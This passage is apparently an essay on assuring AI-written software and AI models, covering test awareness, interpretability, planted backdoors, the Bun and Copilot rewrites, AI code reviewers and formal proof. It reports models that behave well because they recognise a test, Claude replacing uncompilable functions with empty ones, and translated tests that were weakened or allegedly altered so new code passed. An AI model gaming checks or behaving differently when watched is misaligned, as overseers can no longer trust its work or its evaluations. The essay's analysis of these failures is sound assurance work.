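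Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 had described a real person as simulated in its reasoning, and OpenAI found signs of the same suspicion in 0.76 per cent of the real work its staff gave to a model. This advice seems right, but it applies only to failures. A model that misbehaves in a test it recognises has still shown that it can misbehave, but a model may behave well because it recognised the test. Tests can therefore still find faults in a model that recognises them, but passing them is a much weaker reason to trust it.

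### How far interpretability is from code review

Looking inside a network could supply some of the missing confidence if people could read it as they read a program. A common view has been that even its single units, called neurons, are unreadable because each one mixes several unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate those concepts.

They give auditors labels for patterns in a network's activity, much like the names of a program's variables. A reviewer needs more than names, because the car-braking program's variables were clearly named and it still divided by zero. To find a comparable fault in a network, an auditor would have to follow how large numbers of patterns combine in a rare situation. If the auditor had a 90 per cent chance of reading each pattern correctly, independently of the others, they would read all the patterns in a chain of ten correctly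 only about 35 per cent of the time.

A code reviewer can also check the code against its requirements. Developers of ACAS Xu's small networks could write some of their requirements as mathematics and prove that the networks met them, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a helpful or harmless answer.

An explanation of a network may also be incomplete or wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods. One common check is to change the internal pattern that an explanation depends on and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Confidence in the explanation then depends partly on tests, and may not extend to untested situations.

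Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give some models hidden behaviour that no feasible testing or inspection will find. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage, so it is not evidence that faults from ordinary training are this hard to find.

For now, interpretability is more useful for suggesting what to test than for approving a model. In the audit of the model with a bias against AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder showed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government, but the agent still had to question the model about particular policies to identify the bias.

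## Code written by AI systems

"AI-generated decision logic" can mean either a trained network or a program written by a language model. If engineers train a network to decide when a car should brake, the decision comes from weights that nobody can read as rules. If they ask a language model to write a braking program, the model's weights are also unreadable, but the car runs the program, not the model. The program is ordinary source code, so people can review it, run a static analysis tool on it or try to prove it correct.

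The obstacle to inspecting AI-written code is its volume. JPL already had far more code than people could inspect at 300 lines a session, and language models can now produce that much code in days.

### Bun: a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to do this or did it twice, so Bun leaked memory and crashed. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects code that contains many of these mistakes, so it performs a kind of built-in static analysis.

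In May 2026 Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude as they translated Bun into Rust. The work took 11 days, cost about $165,000 at list prices and added about a million lines. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, enough to fill a human inspection session every 14 seconds.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. They received the change without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found that code the compiler had accepted would release memory while another component was still using it, and then release it again. Sumner read the translation guide, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

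The main standard was Bun's existing test suite, which made more than a million checks. It was written in a third language, so it could test either version. Sumner merged the new code into the main version once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaints that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass, which could be true even if no test was skipped or deleted.

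By July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, or one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and the team had fixed them all. One involved an assertion, the kind of built-in check that JPL left switched on in flight. This assertion also contained an instruction to add a file to a list. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of a program, but Rust leaves the kind of assertion Claude used out of the version that users receive, so it left out the instruction too. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, and the developers' own version worked correctly.

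Another fault would have been easier to find by reading the code than by testing it. Claude had used the number 64 where the old program used 2,048, and had left a comment calling it a stand-in. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A search for unfinished work would have found the comment, whereas a test would have needed more than 270,000 file names to expose the fault.

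Nineteen faults is a low count for so much code, but it includes only those that people had noticed before the first stable release. *Bun 1.4* (2026), by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, gives the date of that release as 20 August. This was 14 weeks after Sumner accepted the rewrite, though the release also contained much other work.

Meanwhile, the backlog of undecided changes kept growing. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen later found more than 5,000 open proposals in all and quoted Sumner as saying that most now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

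### GitHub's Copilot and Anthropic's own service

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agents. Stephen Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) reports that the new program has 800,000 lines. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 proposed changes, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). That is an average of 6,250 lines, or about 21 inspection sessions, per change. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

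According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the team replaced one component at a time and released 135 versions along the way. Users therefore tried only a few new components at a time, so engineers had fewer possible causes to consider when something broke. Relying on users to find faults is reasonable for a coding assistant, but not for a reactor's shutdown software.

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit AI agents because the old program serves as the specification, but warns that agents miss the old program's hidden behaviour. Anthropic had this problem when it rewrote the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* reports that Claude produced a first version of the core in about a week. In April about 98 per cent of the tests passed, but when engineers compared the two versions on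 traffic, the results matched for only about a quarter of the inputs. They also found that translating the tests had weakened more than a hundred checks.

Some of the mismatches may have been trivial. Even so, the 98 per cent pass rate was a poor guide to how the program would handle real requests, because the tests did not match the operational profile. Because Claude's answers vary from one run to the next, the engineers ran the model once and replayed its output through the new code, so that they could attribute any difference to the software. They spent months on such checks after the week it took to write the code.

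None of these programs is safety-critical, and one of Bun's 19 faults only printed an extra letter after a package's name. But the limits of the tests would matter more in a car or a reactor. Nobody can estimate a failure rate from Bun's million checks, because programmers chose them to cover features, not to represent real use. Copying an old program also copies its mistakes. Claude reproduced an error at the edge of one of Bun's tables, and users could then trigger it because of the mistaken 64.

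A rewrite is also unusually easy to test, because its outputs can be checked against those of the old program. For a new shutdown system, the developers have to work out the correct outputs themselves.

### Fault rates and AI reviewers

Good evidence about how often AI-written code is wrong is limited. For ten months, Microsoft tracked an AI agent's work on the software that underlies its .NET programming system. Reviewers accepted 67.9 per cent of the agent's proposed changes, compared with 87.1 per cent of those from Microsoft's staff. These figures do not measure how often the code was faulty, because reviewers can reject a correct change or accept a faulty one. The two rates are also hard to compare because people gave the agent different tasks from their own. The experiment began in May 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

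AI reviewers are easier to measure, because researchers can give them programs with known bugs. Anthropic used 21 logic bugs, each of which makes a program break a rule it should follow, such as "this total never exceeds that limit". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 looked for the bugs in four ways, first with only the code and then with the broken rule as well. To get credit, the model had to supply an input on which the faulty and corrected programs behaved differently.

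| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof: arguing in words that the code obeys the rule | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing: running many generated inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution: calculating which inputs lead where | 0 | 2 |

Reading the code did far better than fuzzing here, probably because a logic bug often produces a wrong answer instead of a crash, and a fuzzer cannot detect a wrong answer. In the symbolic execution trial, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code when given the rule, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

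AI reviewers are improving quickly. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this improvement may come from memory, since newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports a test on more ordinary work, 219 proposed changes to open-source programs. The best single-model arrangement caught 61.3 per cent of critical bugs, and two models from different companies caught 66.2 per cent on the same budget of three dollars a review. If two reviewers each caught 61.3 per cent and missed bugs independently, together they would catch 85 per cent. The comparison is rough because the pair had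 to share the budget, but it suggests that the models miss many of the same bugs, much as separate teams of programmers make some of the same mistakes.

With a 66.2 per cent chance of catching each critical bug, reviewers would have about a 71 per cent chance of missing at least one in a change with three, if the chances were independent. That catch rate is useful for a few dollars, but it falls far short of justifying a belief that a shutdown program has no faults.

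AI reviewers also create work for people. In one of GitHub's setups, 75 per cent of the comments pointed to real problems, so someone had to dismiss the rest. The same article describes a study by the security firm Forescout in which automated analysis of networking software took about ten hours and found 312 possible vulnerabilities. Checking them took about 80 more hours, and 99 of the vulnerabilities were real.

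### AI-written code and safety cases under the rules

Safety standards mostly apply to a program regardless of who or what wrote it. Under DO-178C, for example, AI-written airliner code would need the same tracing, tests and reviews as any other. The standard's wording might allow a second copy of the model that wrote the code to count as an independent reviewer, but the evidence of shared blind spots is a good reason not to treat it as one.

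NASA's Software Engineering Handbook advises projects that incorporate AI to follow software assurance practices from development to retirement. It defines an AI system as software that uses models to produce results such as predictions or actions. A conventional program written by an AI model does not fit that definition, so NASA's ordinary requirements for tests and static analysis would still apply to it.

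In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) examine whether language models should write or check safety cases. They cite the FAA's plan for assuring the safety of AI, which suggests that AI applications could generate certification documents automatically, as an example of growing enthusiasm. They surveyed 14 works to find out whether there was any science behind this enthusiasm and were not persuaded. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As quotes their conclusion that "much remains to be demonstrated" before the models are fit for this use in engineering and certification.

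The caution about using AI to write safety cases was based on the models of early 2025. Today's models are much better, but somebody still has to show that the safety cases they write lead to correct decisions. Engineers have little evidence of that even for safety cases written by people.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, writes that engineers should for now justify using AI to produce assurance cases, but may in future have to justify not using it. He also distinguishes people who produce a good safety case because they struggle from people who produce one despite struggling. If engineers notice gaps because of the effort of writing, they may miss those gaps when a model does the writing for them. The engineer in charge of making tables from the code at Darlington likewise valued that work because it forced people to look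 at the code.

### Cheaper proofs

Formal proof might avoid the problem of volume altogether. A proof can be hundreds of thousands of lines long without anyone having to read it, because a small, trusted program checks every step. The check works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

The usual human benchmark is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls how programs share a computer's memory and processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The project took about 20 person-years, including 11 for the proof itself and much of the rest for reusable tools. Writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The last stage of the proof, which compared the C code with a detailed design, exposed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of them.

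Proving 8,700 lines in eleven person-years works out to about 790 lines per person-year. At that rate, proving a program the size of GitHub's would take one person about 1,000 years, even if the effort grew no faster than the length. This is why Airbus replaced tests with proof one small function at a time.

Language models can do much of this work. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications, mostly for short programs, and asked them to write code with a machine-checkable proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

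Proving many short programs correct is much easier than proving one kernel correct, because a kernel's parts all depend on each other. But if models have since improved as much at proof as at review, the effort of writing proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle.

Somebody would still have to read the specification. The most abstract description of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. Engineers would still have to test the finished system, because the original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

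### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose a developer asks a language model for software to control an insulin pump, with a proof that the pump never delivers more than five units in an hour. A program that never delivers any insulin meets this requirement, and the proof is trivial. Claude did something similar while translating Bun. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced the functions that would not compile with empty ones.

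The developer therefore adds a second requirement: each hour, the pump must deliver the dose that a doctor's table gives for the patient's blood sugar, up to the limit of five units. The model writes:

```
def hourly_dose(blood_sugar):            # units of insulin
    return min(doctors_table[blood_sugar], 5)
```

A tool can now prove that the program meets both requirements for every blood sugar level in the table. But insulin keeps working for several hours. If the patient's blood sugar is still high at one, two and three o'clock, the pump can deliver 15 units before the first dose has worn off, and blood sugar may later fall dangerously low. The doctor's table was meant for a patient with no insulin in the body, and neither requirement mentions earlier doses.

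Tests based on the same two requirements would also pass, as they could have for MCAS. A doctor reading the requirements might spot the omission, and so might an engineer who ran the program for a simulated day with a realistic model of a patient.

Anthropic's experiment with the 21 bugs suggests that finding bugs by proof depends heavily on having the right requirement. Informal proofs exposed all 21 when the researchers supplied the requirement, but only eight when the model had to infer it from the code. A model can propose a specification, but if it also writes the program and the proof, the checker shows only that the three agree, just as the weakened tests in Anthropic's rewrite agreed with the new code.
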